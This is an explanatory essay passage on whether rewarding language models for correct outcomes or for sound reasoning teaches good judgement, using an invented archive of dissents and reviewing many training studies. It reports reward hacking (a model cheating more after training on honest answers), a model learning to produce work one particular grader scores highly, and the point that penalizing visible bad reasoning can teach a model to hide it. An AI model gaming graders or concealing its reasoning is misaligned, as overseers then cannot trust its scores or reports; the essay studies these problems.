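Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can check a conclusion against the record without anyone judging the argument. Developers already train language models this way on mathematics, programming and forecasting. Any conclusion about dissent is an inference from their results. What the model learns also depends on how the developer uses the label.

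### Copying the hits or scoring every attempt

The simplest method is to train a model to imitate the dissents that proved right. In the archive of 1,000 invented dissents, 160 proved right, and careful and careless dissenters wrote 80 each. A model that reproduces this mixture will object carelessly half the time, which is better than the 80% in the full archive. But the training treats all 160 alike, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer careful dissent.

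Copying works better if the developer can repeat it. The model is now careful half the time. Suppose it writes 1,000 objections to new launches. At the same success rates, 200 of its 500 careful objections and 50 of its 500 careless ones prove right, so 80% of the hits are careful. If the model copies those, 94% of its next hits will be careful. But every round needs new launches with known results, and an archive of old disputes provides only one round.

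Reinforcement learning scores the failures too. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes a group of answers to the same question and gives each right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0. It then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For simplicity, suppose the model wrote all 1,000 dissents and they form a single group. The average score is 0.16, so each dissent that proved right is 0.84 above average and each one that proved wrong is 0.16 below.

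| Dissents | Total from hits | Total from misses | Average per dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 careful | 80 × 0.84 = 67.2 | 120 × −0.16 = −19.2 | +0.24 |
| 800 careless | 80 × 0.84 = 67.2 | 720 × −0.16 = −115.2 | −0.06 |

The hits add the same amount to both rows, so the difference between them comes only from the misses. On average, training encourages careful dissent and discourages careless dissent, although the training program has no labels for which is which. This pressure continues even once 80% of the model's dissents are careful. The average score is then 0.34, with careful dissents 0.06 above it and careless ones 0.24 below.

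This works only if the program counts misses and careful dissent proves right more often than careless dissent. If the developer kept only the hits, every dissent would score 1 and none would beat the average. If careless dissents proved right 40% of the time, like careful ones, training would favor neither. Even when both conditions hold, the program gets individual cases wrong. Ruth's objection earns +0.84 and Colin's −0.16, and it takes many other cases to outweigh them.

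### Right outcomes with bad motives

A model that copies right answers can also learn the reasoning that came with them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) demonstrates this with reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating at the task. The researchers had a model solve problems under instructions that encouraged cheating. They discarded every answer in which it cheated, then trained it on the remaining honest answers with the instructions removed. Afterwards, the model cheated more often.

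Every answer in the training set was honest, so the outcome labels were perfect. But the reasoning written before those answers discussed cheating more than usual, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned from that reasoning. Similarly, a model trained to copy Ruth's memo might learn to consult the calendar as well as to vote no. Scoring every attempt would offer some protection, because most objections based on the calendar would fail and count against using it. It would offer less protection against a bad motive that usually leads to good results.

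### Whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022) is an early comparison that used grade-school arithmetic word problems. Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers alone gave about as many right answers as training on the steps. To get the steps right as well, they needed feedback on the steps or a trained model that imitated such feedback.

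Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, are more optimistic about rewarding answers. Their main theorem generalizes the sum in the table. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, *α* the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and *β* the same chance for an unsound one. The average score is *pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*. Sound attempts therefore beat the average by

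(1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)

and unsound ones fall short of it by *p*(*α* − *β*). With the archive's figures (*p* = 0.2, *α* = 0.4, *β* = 0.1), these come to 0.24 and 0.06. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the size of the effect but not its direction. The theorem assumes a large group of attempts and, more importantly, that *α* is greater than *β*.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model and a version that other researchers had trained by rewarding right answers. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts at every problem. When one right answer among the attempts counted as solving the problem, the original model caught up with the trained version and even overtook it. Other researchers had taken such results to mean that this kind of training only makes a model quicker at finding solutions it could already reach.

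Wen and colleagues then required at least one attempt to have both a right answer and sound reasoning, the combined label. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one however many attempts were allowed on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the untrained model's data had been collected, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. The difference was less clear on two other sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on a third, which included a lot of physics.

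Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves to see when the reasoning improved. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising slowly. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training problems right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. Another language model graded the reasoning, checking each solution several times, and the researchers confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

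The theorem's algebra works for any feature that correlates with right answers, not only sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why models write longer solutions as training continues. If dissenters who sounded confident were right more often, a model would learn to sound confident. Wen and colleagues accept that *α* may not always exceed *β*, because a model can have a mistaken habit that happens to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce that habit.

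### Flawed reasoning that keeps working

A flawed positive is a right answer whose written reasoning contains an error that should have invalidated it. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that these made up 20% to 40% of right answers in three models. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding right answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed around 30%.

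The number of flawed positives can rise sharply even if their share of correct answers stays constant. Hypothetically, if accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, flawed positives would rise from 6 to 18 in every 100 attempts. That can happen only if unsound attempts become more common or more likely to reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues expected *β* to fall during training, so this result is hard to reconcile with theirs. The difference may come from the graders or from the models, since Wen and colleagues' model was more than four times as large.

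Ding and colleagues see some benefit in flawed positives as well as harm. They were most common on problems that the model rarely got right, where a shortcut gave it some success to build on. When the researchers scored them as failures from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up clearly better. Similarly, a model that almost never objects correctly might benefit early on from some credit for objections that are right for the wrong reasons, but the same credit might hold it back later.

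How often a right answer comes from flawed reasoning also depends on the form of the question. Ding and colleagues trained a larger model on answers alone, and people checked 20 of its right answers on each of three tests. They found flawed reasoning in four on the 2024 AIME, one on the 2025 AIME, and ten on a multiple-choice science test. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, whereas a guess among a few options will often be right. A vote on whether to launch has only two options, so it should be even easier to get right for bad reasons.

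Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted flawed positives into six kinds. They had trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by giving it 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its most common fault was applying a rule without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero. Some faults were harmless, like getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asked only for the size of the number. The example of a numerical coincidence, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get the correct answer of 1/4, is closer to Ruth's luck.

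A "miracle step" is a sudden jump to the right result after confused or invalid steps. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer. To test this, they made it answer with no written reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems where it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flawed positive. They think memorized answers are a likely cause but haven't proved it.

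A miracle step may come from recalling a memorized answer rather than from a lucky guess. Such recall is reliable and doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so unsound attempts would often succeed, and an outcome reward would do little to discourage them.

This problem is serious for an archive of famous disputes, because a language model has probably read how they ended. Asked to assess the 1962 estimate on Cuba, it could object because it remembers the missiles, then write whatever argument came easily. Scoring by outcome would reward it every time, but it would learn nothing about when to object to next year's estimate, whose outcome it can't have read. A developer could avoid this by using only disputes settled after the model's training data ended, though there may be few.

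Counting only right answers also made the small model look much better than it was. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME, it got the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but by sound reasoning on only 26.7%. Mang and colleagues trained a second copy with a reward for its reasoning, and it produced 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 from the first. They don't report how many the model produced before either kind of training, so the outcome reward may have created the miracle steps or just not removed them.

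Larger models also reached right answers by flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 a set of 32 problems on which the small model's right answers had all come from flawed reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 right, four of them by flawed reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them by flawed reasoning. They chose the problems to provoke this fault, so one would expect lower rates on ordinary problems.

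### Reasoning that makes no difference

A model's argument can also be sound yet have no effect on its answer, just as a panel member can carry a damning test report in his bag and never consider it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting a model's written reasoning short at different points and making it answer early. If the answer is just as likely after a few words as after the whole argument, it was in effect settled before the reasoning began.

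Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers. On 19 of them, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after training. On 17, another model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone than it had been before the training. Both measures improved reliably only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer these puzzles without writing any reasoning. Where the reasoning had ended up with little influence and little useful content, the model did about as well without it. It had learned to solve the puzzle without the reasoning, so rewarding right answers did not shape what it wrote there. These were small models and artificial puzzles, and a larger model facing a harder problem may need its reasoning more. But a model trained on whether past dissents proved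 right could learn good judgement about when to object and still write memos that don't explain that judgement. Those memos would then be a poor basis for a panel to decide whether to trust the objection.

### When false credit slows learning and when it reverses it

Credit for a careless dissent is an error in the reward, and there is a theory of what such errors do. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a program that sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes fails to reward right ones. The result depends on a single number:

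*J* = share of right answers that get credit − share of wrong answers that get credit

If *J* is above zero, training drives out the wrong answers, and errors in the reward mainly slow this down. If *J* is zero, training has no overall direction. If *J* is below zero, the wrong answers spread until they take over.

The same reasoning applies to dissent, with careful and careless dissents in place of right and wrong answers. The outcome label credits 40% of the careful dissents in the archive and 10% of the careless ones, so *J* is 0.3 and the model should learn to be careful. The combined label credits 32% and 2%, so its *J* is also 0.3, even though 80% of the dissents it credits were careful, compared with 50% for the outcome label. That difference matters a great deal if a developer trains a model to copy the credited dissents. In reinforcement learning, both labels reward careful dissent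 more often than careless dissent by the same margin, at least before GRPO rescales the scores.

The invented market for new products shows how *J* can turn negative. Over all 1,000 products, rewarding right predictions would favour Anna, who always predicted a flop, over Ben by 15 percentage points. In an archive of only the 50 big hits, *J* would be −0.8, and training would make Ben's method more common. An archive of famous disasters could also make *J* negative for dissent, and more training would then make the model worse.

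*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a test of the theory on real false credit, in which three families of models were trained on programming tasks whose automatic tests passed some faulty programs. The tests were still right more often than not, so the theory predicted that the faulty programs would not spread, and they didn't in any of the families. But their share fell in only one family. In the other two it stayed flat, even when the researchers ran the training for twice as long. This resembles the steady 30% that Ding and colleagues found. False credit may therefore leave a lasting share of bad work even when it is tolerable on average.

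The average can also hide where the problem is. In one of the runs that looked harmless overall, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, most of them in tasks that could have been identified in advance. An archive of dissent could have similar weak spots. For example, if projects nearly always run over budget, anyone who objects to a budget will nearly always be proved right, so *J* might be negative for those objections even if it is positive over the whole archive.

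More careful checking of the answers wouldn't solve this. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *ContextRL* that even a perfect checker can't tell attempts with good reasoning from those with bad reasoning if both reach the right answer and the checker is given only that answer. They also note that when success is rare, every attempt in a group may fail, and the model then learns nothing because all the scores are equal. A model that objects correctly once in 50 attempts would have only about a 15% chance of doing so at least once in a group of eight.

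### How closely reasoning and results are connected

Outcome rewards can teach careful checking when results depend closely on reasoning. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to judge other models' solutions. The judge wrote out its reasoning, marked each step right or wrong, and then gave a verdict on whether the whole solution was correct. Its reward depended only on that verdict.

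It got better at marking the steps anyway. On a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, one small model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions. This makes sense, because a judge that spots a mistaken step is more likely to reach the right verdict. The gains were much smaller on tasks in which a model searches for information or uses tools over several turns; the same model's score rose from 43.7 to 49.1.

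Fan and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much the judge's thoughts must reveal about which steps are sound:

minimum = uncertainty about the verdict beforehand − a penalty for errors in the verdict − uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if you knew which steps were sound

The last term is small in mathematics, because a solution whose steps are all sound nearly always has the right answer, but it is large in dissent. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. In the archive, uncertainty about whether a dissent will prove right is 0.63 bits, and knowing whether the dissent was careful reduces it only to 0.57. The best guess about any dissent is still that it will prove wrong, which is mistaken 16% of the time and brings a penalty of 0.63. The minimum is therefore 0.63 − 0.63 − 0.57, or −0.57. The amount learned can't be negative anyway, so the proof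 guarantees nothing here. A model might still learn to recognise careful dissent from its results, but from a much weaker signal than a judge of mathematics gets.

### Models trained to forecast

Forecasting is closer to dissent than mathematics is, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model on about 110,000 questions about events, most of them generated automatically. They rewarded the model according to how close its probability came to what happened. Its forecasts, averaged over seven attempts per question, were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, and better calibrated. So outcome rewards can teach good judgement even when luck affects every result.

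But they needed many events. When a model attempts a mathematical problem eight times, its lucky and unlucky attempts tend to cancel out. When it makes eight forecasts about Colin's launch, the same badly fitted clamp affects the scores of all eight. Forecasts that give weight to the bearing tests score worse than those that ignore them, and only more launches would change that, even if the model made 800 forecasts instead of eight. No archive of dissent is likely to contain 110,000 independent cases.

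GRPO normally divides the scores by their spread within each question. Turtel and colleagues also removed this step, which can exaggerate the reward for a lucky answer. If four of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a push of 1 after the division. If only one is right, it gets a push of 2.6. Suppose seven attempts at Ruth's launch assess the rocket sensibly and vote to go, and one votes no because it is Friday. When the valve sticks, the Friday attempt gets the push of 2.6, the largest possible in a group of eight.

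Asking for probabilities has another advantage over rewarding flat votes. A model that could tell its careful objections from its careless ones would learn to give the careful ones a 40% chance of being right and the careless ones 10%. In the launch example the consensus already put the chance of failure at 10%, so the model would in effect dissent only when it had a good reason. If it couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it would learn to give every objection 16%.

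The forecasting result is weaker evidence about reasons, because Turtel and colleagues penalized gibberish and missing explanations but not bad arguments. Good probabilities are consistent with good reasoning, but Yu and colleagues' puzzles show that a model can also learn to answer well while its written reasoning stops mattering to the answer.

### Paying extra for a correct minority

Rewarding only right answers pushes a model to follow a consensus that is usually right. In a study by He and colleagues, when three models split two to one, the lone dissenter was right 25.5% of the time. If such questions had only two possible answers, agreeing with the majority would earn 0.745 points on average and dissenting would earn 0.255, so a model that couldn't distinguish good dissent from bad would learn to conform.

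A bonus for correct dissent makes dissent worthwhile at lower odds of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, or 1 + *b* points if it goes against the majority. A dissenter with probability *p* of being right averages *p*(1 + *b*) points by dissenting and 1 − *p* by agreeing, so dissenting scores higher whenever *p* is above 1/(2 + *b*). With no bonus, the threshold is 50%. A bonus of 1 lowers it to a third, which encourages a model to speak up when it has a fairly strong doubt. A bonus of 2 lowers it to a quarter. Lone dissenters were right slightly more often than that, so a model could score highest by always dissenting.

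The experiment in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* gave a model extra reward for rejecting a false consensus, which is probably the closest anyone has come to rewarding a correct minority. But its made-up consensus was right only half the time, so a model trained on it would tend to learn to ignore other people's opinions. That helps against flattery but would be a bad habit on Ruth's panel, where the others have studied the rocket and are usually right. An archive used for training would need to keep the consensus about as reliable as it really was.

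## What a model learns when sound reasoning is rewarded

Colin gets credit under a process label but not under an outcome label, and the process label could also be the better training signal. In the archive of 1,000 invented dissents, the reviewer passed 80% of the careful dissents and 20% of the careless ones. Rewarding the dissents she passed would therefore favour careful dissent by 60 percentage points, while rewarding those that proved right would favour it by 30. With the weaker reviewer, who passed 60% of the careful dissents and 40% of the careless ones, the margin would be only 20 points.

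A process reward depends heavily on the grader, and training pushes a model towards whatever the grader scores highly. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where arguments are easier to grade than those in a launch memo, so applying it to dissent is an inference.

### Scoring an argument

One way to grade an argument is to score each step. Here is Colin's argument, with invented scores for how likely each step is to be sound given the evidence he had.

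| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| In tests, 31 of 40 bearings from the new batch cracked. | 0.95 |
| The flight will shake the pump about as hard as the tests did. | 0.90 |
| The pump earned its good record with older bearings, so the record says little about these. | 0.90 |
| The new bearings will therefore probably crack in flight. | 0.80 |
| The launch will therefore fail. | 0.70 |

A training program needs one number, so it has to combine these scores. Multiplying them gives 0.43 and averaging them gives 0.85. The choice matters more for Ruth. Suppose she gets 0.99 for saying that this is the thirteenth launch and it is a Friday, 0.02 for saying that such launches fail, and 0.95 for correctly inferring from this that the launch will fail. Her product is 0.02. Her average is 0.65, because the two good steps make up for the absurd one. Multiplying has a drawback too, because it lowers the score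 of longer arguments. If Colin added five more steps that each scored 0.95, his product would fall from 0.43 to 0.33.

A rubric scores the whole argument on several criteria. A panel might give up to two points each for relevant evidence, answering the best objection, confidence that fits the evidence, and saying what would change the dissenter's mind. Colin might get two points for each of the first two, one for confidence because he said the launch *will* fail when he had grounds only for "probably", and zero for the last because he didn't say what would change his mind. Ruth would get zero on all four. A rubric can penalize omissions, which step scores can't, but step scores show more precisely where an argument goes wrong.

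Grading by people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) includes instructions for a model that checks mathematical solutions step by step. The checker may look at later steps to see where the solution is heading, but it must judge each step only on what the solution has established up to that point. Colin's grader would need a similar rule to keep the clamp from affecting his score.

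*MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on mathematical problems that include images, describes a cheaper, automated way to label steps. A model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step counts as reliable if most of the continuations reach the right answer. This works in mathematics because good steps tend to lead to right answers. But if a model continued Ruth's memo eight times from her claim about thirteenth launches, all eight versions would probably predict failure. Since the rocket did break up, her superstition would get a perfect score. Colin's evidence about the bearings would score close to zero, because most continuations from it would predict success. When applied to dissent, this method would therefore score each step by the outcome, even though its labels look like process labels.

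### The first comparisons

In the best-known early work on step labels, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, neutral or negative. They used the resulting labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions, to train a step scorer, a model that predicts whether each step is correct. They trained a second scorer only on whether solutions reached the right answer. For each new problem, each scorer then picked the solution it rated highest from many candidates.

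The step scorer's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the scorer trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed, and the scorer trained on step labels again did better.

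That makes step labels a good way to train a judge. It doesn't show that rewarding good steps improves the model that writes the solutions, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't try to improve that model. Their labellers also knew the correct final answer, which they could use to correct their own misunderstandings. This makes sense in mathematics, where a wrong answer proves that the solution contains a mistake. But graders who knew the outcome in Colin's case would be looking for a mistake he didn't make.

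In a 2022 comparison on grade-school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions. The best model rewarded directly for final answers made a reasoning error in 12.4% of its right answers, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on steps. However, the people checking the steps often disagreed. The figures fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if we count only errors that both raters found, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if we count errors that either rater found. Raters would probably disagree more about whether an engineer had good grounds for an objection than they did about arithmetic.

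### Why newer comparisons disagree

Two comparisons from 2026 used process scores as the reward itself and got opposite results. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a very small model on the same kind of arithmetic problems, from a collection called GSM8K. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained two larger models and also tested them on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. The table gives the share of final answers that were right.

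| Comparison | Model | Test | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 39.8% | 14.2% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 61.7% | 61.0% |

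The grader probably explains much of the difference. Palandye and colleagues used a program that compared each calculation with a worked solution, which is difficult for a model to fool. The last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the final answer, so their process reward also included some outcome reward. Agrawal and colleagues used a trained step scorer, which can be biased. During training on hard problems, the scorer's ratings rose quickly while the share of right answers barely changed.

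They also had a second scorer, which had played no part in the training, rate the model's work. The average score was 0.51 from the first scorer but only 0.03 from the second, because the model had learned to produce work that the first scorer in particular rated highly. One answer sets out its geometry in neat numbered steps that look plausible individually, but it contains a basic error and gets the problem wrong. The larger model lost hardly any accuracy, so the damage may depend on model size.

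Process rewards did not necessarily improve reasoning, even when they raised accuracy. Palandye and colleagues say in their abstract that process rewards led to more valid steps, but their results show the opposite. In a small sample of 45 questions they examined closely, the reasoning was valid 22% of the time after process rewards, 40% after outcome rewards and 56% before any training. The process-trained model wrote about six and a half more steps than the worked solutions, and its steps often contradicted one another. Rewarding a model for every correct statement can encourage it to write more of them.

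### A grader for proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek had more success by putting most of its effort into the grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Even when there is one, getting it right doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

Mathematicians first scored sample proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A language model was then trained as a verifier, which lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians' score.

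This reward had a loophole because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while citing flaws that didn't exist. It would then be right for the wrong reasons, like Ruth. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by training a second checker to confirm that the alleged flaws were real and justified the score. The checker's average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

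The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. The proof counted for 76% of its reward and the honesty and accuracy of its self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof could still earn 24% of the full reward if the model admitted that it was worthless and explained why, but would earn nothing if the model called it perfect. If a panel rewarded dissent this way, Ruth would get a little credit for admitting that she had no evidence about the rocket.

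With a lot of computing time, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The results are good evidence that a model can learn from a trained grader of reasoning without being given the right answers.

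But a valid proof guarantees its conclusion, so a grader of proofs never has to score anyone like Colin. Mathematicians also agree far more about what makes a proof valid than engineers do about how much weight to give a bearing test. The second checker is probably the most useful part of the design for dissent. Tetlock and Mellers worried that colleagues who dislike an analyst's conclusion will find fault with her methods. Requiring a second person to confirm each fault would give her some protection.

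### Learning from failed attempts

The closest mathematical equivalent of a sound but unvindicated dissent is a solution that gets most steps right but reaches the wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models could learn from such solutions by copying them. The table shows the best accuracy that one of these models, Google's Gemma-2-2B, reached on MATH-500 after copying different sets of solutions.

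| Solutions the model copied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by people | 17% |
| The same solutions, reworded by a larger model | 20% |
| Written by the larger model, right answers | 23% |
| Written by the larger model, wrong answers | 19% |
| Written by the larger model to be flawed throughout, wrong answers | 8% |

An outcome label would fail the last two sets equally. But the small model scored 19% after learning to copy ordinary failed attempts and 8% after learning to copy thoroughly bad reasoning, compared with 12% with no training. The same larger model wrote both sets, and both were about equally easy for the small model to predict at first, so style alone doesn't explain the difference. The soundness of the steps seems to matter even when the answer is wrong.

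Style also matters. Rewording the human solutions raised accuracy from 17% to 20%, although the mathematics was supposed to stay the same. Chandra and colleagues think models learn more easily from text that resembles their own, which may partly explain why training on failed attempts worked better than training on correct solutions written by people.

They also read twenty of the larger model's solutions, ten with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of these four was for a problem about how many ways a student can choose four courses, including English and at least one in mathematics. The solution counts some combinations more than once, leaves others out and arrives at nine, which happens to be correct.

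On grade-school arithmetic, copying the failed attempts worked slightly better than copying solutions with right answers. But on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the same small model scored 16% after copying failed attempts and 36% after copying correct solutions. Chandra and colleagues tested only copying and measured success by final answers, so they can't tell whether the models' own reasoning improved.

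These results are a good reason to keep Colin's memo in a training set. His reasoning was better than that of the failed solutions, since nobody at the meeting could have corrected his only false premise. But whoever assembles the set would need to check the reasoning first, because the failed dissents will also include many from people like the second Ruth, whose thirteenth launch went well.

### What the grader doesn't see

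A grader can give a high score to reasoning that is fluent but unsound. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to find the largest possible value of an expression with four variables. The model assumed that all four were equal and answered 0.75, when the true maximum is about 0.81. The rest of the solution was orderly and plausible, and a step scorer gave the solution 0.736 out of 1, which was higher than the average for the other wrong solutions to the problem.

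Checking the details more strictly may not help. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6% of a model's right answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid arguments passed every check of their form and arithmetic, and failed only when a program checked them against how the quantities in the problem depended on one another. A grader of launch memos would similarly need to know how a rocket works, and an engineer with that knowledge may well have sat on the panel.

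A grader can also favour the way the majority reasons. Palandye and colleagues' program credited steps that matched a worked solution, so a model that took a different valid route could lose marks. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions from their labellers for this reason. If the majority's report on a launch served as the worked solution, Colin would lose marks for ignoring the pump's flight record, even though ignoring it was the point of his objection.

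The technician with the trained ear would do badly under any of these systems because she never writes down her good grounds. Similarly, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* notes that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written argument is invalid. A written argument can also have little influence on the answer, as with Yu and colleagues' puzzles. A process reward improves the text that the grader sees, but it may not improve the judgement behind it. Penalizing a model for visibly bad reasoning can also teach it to hide that reasoning instead of abandoning it.

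Similarly, the human forecasters in the IARPA tournament who were scored on process wrote the most persuasive comments but were not the most accurate.

### Using both signals

Since outcome labels reward luck and process labels reward presentation, many designers combine them. Adding the two scores, the obvious method, is unreliable. When Palandye and colleagues gave the process score 90% of the weight, their model scored 61.1%, between its results with each reward alone. When they gave it 10%, the model scored only 49.3%, worse than with either reward alone. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) reports that some simple ways of combining the scores can make training collapse.

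Adding more scoring rules doesn't always help. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model invent 50 extra rewards for arithmetic, then tested them in training. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.609 with only the basic rewards, 0.795 with a well-chosen set, and 0.047 with five extra rewards drawn at random.

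In other designs, the outcome determines when the process score counts. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search for visual information, multiplies the process score by the outcome score, so a wrong answer gets zero and a right answer gets more if the search was better. This is a graded version of the combined label. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses the process score to choose which attempts to train on, keeping those where process and outcome agree. This would tend to exclude both Ruth and Colin from the training set. The model then wouldn't learn superstition from Ruth or learn from Colin's case to ignore test reports, but it also couldn't learn from him how to read them.

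Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give some credit for good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. They subtract the average process score of the wrong answers from each wrong answer's score, so wrong answers as a group gain nothing from their process scores. In their example, the score of 0.736 becomes a bonus of 0.093. If other attempts at the same launch had proved right, training would still discourage Colin's memo, but less than a worse objection. If every attempt had failed, training would encourage the better ones. A model trained this way scored 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for a model rewarded only for answers.

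Agrawal and colleagues keep the two signals further apart by using process scores only when every attempt at a problem is wrong, which is when outcome rewards give the model nothing to learn from. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems. With this rule, it reached 41.6% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% with outcome rewards and 14.2% with process scores alone. The rule has an odd consequence for dissent, though. If eight attempts at Colin's launch all objected, the best-argued objection would earn the most. If one of them instead voted to launch because it was a sunny day, only the outcome would count, and the seven objections would be penalized equally.

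The archive shows why tying process scores to outcomes can be worth the extra effort. Suppose careless dissenters learn to write impressive memos, and the reviewer passes 90% of their memos instead of 20%. The last two columns give the average reward for a careful dissent minus the average for a careless one.

| Reward | Ruth | Colin | Advantage of careful dissent, alert reviewer | Advantage of careful dissent, fooled reviewer |
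|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Process only | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Half of each, added | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Multiplied | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The process reward is the best of the four when the reviewer is alert, but it is the only one that favours careless dissent when she is fooled. Multiplying the scores protects against this, because an impressive memo then earns nothing unless its conclusion is also right. But it also means that Colin gets nothing, however good the reviewer is.

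### When the outcome comes late or never

Multiplying has another disadvantage for dissent. The reward can't be calculated until the outcome of the launch is known, and there is no outcome if the objection persuades the panel to cancel the launch. Such an objection would receive no reward or be dropped from the training set, so a model could learn that unpersuasive objections are better.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, also work with one kind of label that is scarce, but in mathematics the scarce kind is the step label. Their step scorer learns from a small number of human step labels and a larger number of final answers. For each step it estimates the chance that the step breaks a valid argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. If *v* is the chance that the argument was valid before the step, the chance afterwards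 is

*v* × (1 − chance of breaking it) + (1 − *v*) × chance of repairing it

Suppose somebody finds the loose clamp before the launch, which leaves Colin's argument with a 10% chance of being valid. He then withdraws his objection. This has a 5% chance of breaking the argument if it was valid and an 80% chance of repairing it if it was broken, so the argument now has about an 82% chance of being valid (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8). A scorer that stopped at the first mistake would give him no credit for changing his mind.

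But the method also treats a right final answer as a sign that the argument ended in a valid state. Gan and colleagues reduced the resulting errors by choosing training data that another model had already filtered. These errors would be much more common with dissent. The scorer would learn to treat Ruth's argument as valid because she succeeded, and to look for a nonexistent break in Colin's because he failed.

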